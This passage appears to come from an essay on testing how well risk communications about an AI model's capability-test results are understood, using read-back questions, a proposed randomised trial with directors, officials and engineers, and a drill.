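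The mental models approach is well regarded, but few researchers have tested the messages it produces. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* found over 100 papers that used it, of which only 12 compared the resulting message with another. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in what people knew. But only five assigned readers at random, and only four tested the message on its intended audience.

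### Asking readers to state it back

A quicker check is to let someone read the message, take it away and ask what they would tell a colleague. Asking "Is that clear?" is much less useful, because people tend to say yes. For the board paper, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Good answer | Answer that shows a problem |
|---|---|---|
| What did the test find? | "It broke into 8 of 20 practice networks, and 10 with more time" | "It can break into 40% of companies" |
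| What is the main doubt? | "It's a small sample, and nobody has tested the new safeguards on this model" | "The testers don't really know anything" |
| What do we have to decide? | "Whether to release on 16 June if the safeguards pass" | "Nothing, it's for information" |

Testing a sentence on even a few readers can expose a serious problem. If half of all readers would misunderstand it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will. If only one reader in ten would, the chance is 41%, so the sentence isn't necessarily clear just because all five understand it.

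The company should repeat the questions two weeks later. Williams describes research in which people remembered exact details for a short time but then kept only the gist. If the gist directors keep is "below the threshold", the paper has failed, even if they could recite every number on the day.

### A trial with directors, officials and engineers

A small trial could show whether separate versions are worth writing. Researchers would recruit 24 directors, 24 officials and 24 engineers from outside the company. Half of each group, chosen at random, would read only the shared paragraph, and the other half would read the full version for their role. Everyone would then state the finding, the doubt and the decision, choose what to do next and list any remaining questions. People who didn't know which text each participant had read would mark the answers.

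*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about health advice from chatbots, offers some useful precautions. The researchers first ran a pilot with ten people. They didn't tell participants the aim or hypotheses, so that they wouldn't give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and used prepared conversations so that differences between chatbot answers wouldn't affect the results.

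With 36 readers of each text, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a large difference, such as 60% correct answers with one text and 90% with the other. It couldn't show which text was better for directors alone, because the group would be too small. If 9 of 12 directors answered correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would be 47% to 91%. Recruitment could also be hard. In a postal survey about chemical risks at small companies, cited in the review of the mental-models method, only 7–12% replied. At that rate, researchers would need to invite about 200 to 340 directors to get 24.

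If the shared paragraph alone worked just as well, the company should send it to everyone with a line about what each reader has to do. That would be less work and leave less room for inconsistencies between versions.

In a second round, each participant would also receive another audience's version. For half of them, the researchers would change that version's rating to "below threshold". The researchers could then see whether the conflicting ratings delayed decisions or lowered trust in the testers, which the weather studies can't show for people in these jobs. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the change to all participants.

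Participants would still be dealing with an imaginary model, and they might respond differently to a real one. Weyrich's work found such a difference with weather warnings. In an online experiment, people who read about a storm's likely impact were more inclined to protect themselves than people who read a standard warning. But when a Swiss weather app sent its users real wind warnings, describing the impact made no difference.

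A company could run a drill to get closer to real conditions. It would tell staff and directors to expect an invented result, clearly labelled as such, within the next three months, then send it on an ordinary working day. It would measure how long someone takes to restrict the practice model, since people can acknowledge a message within minutes and do nothing about it for a week.
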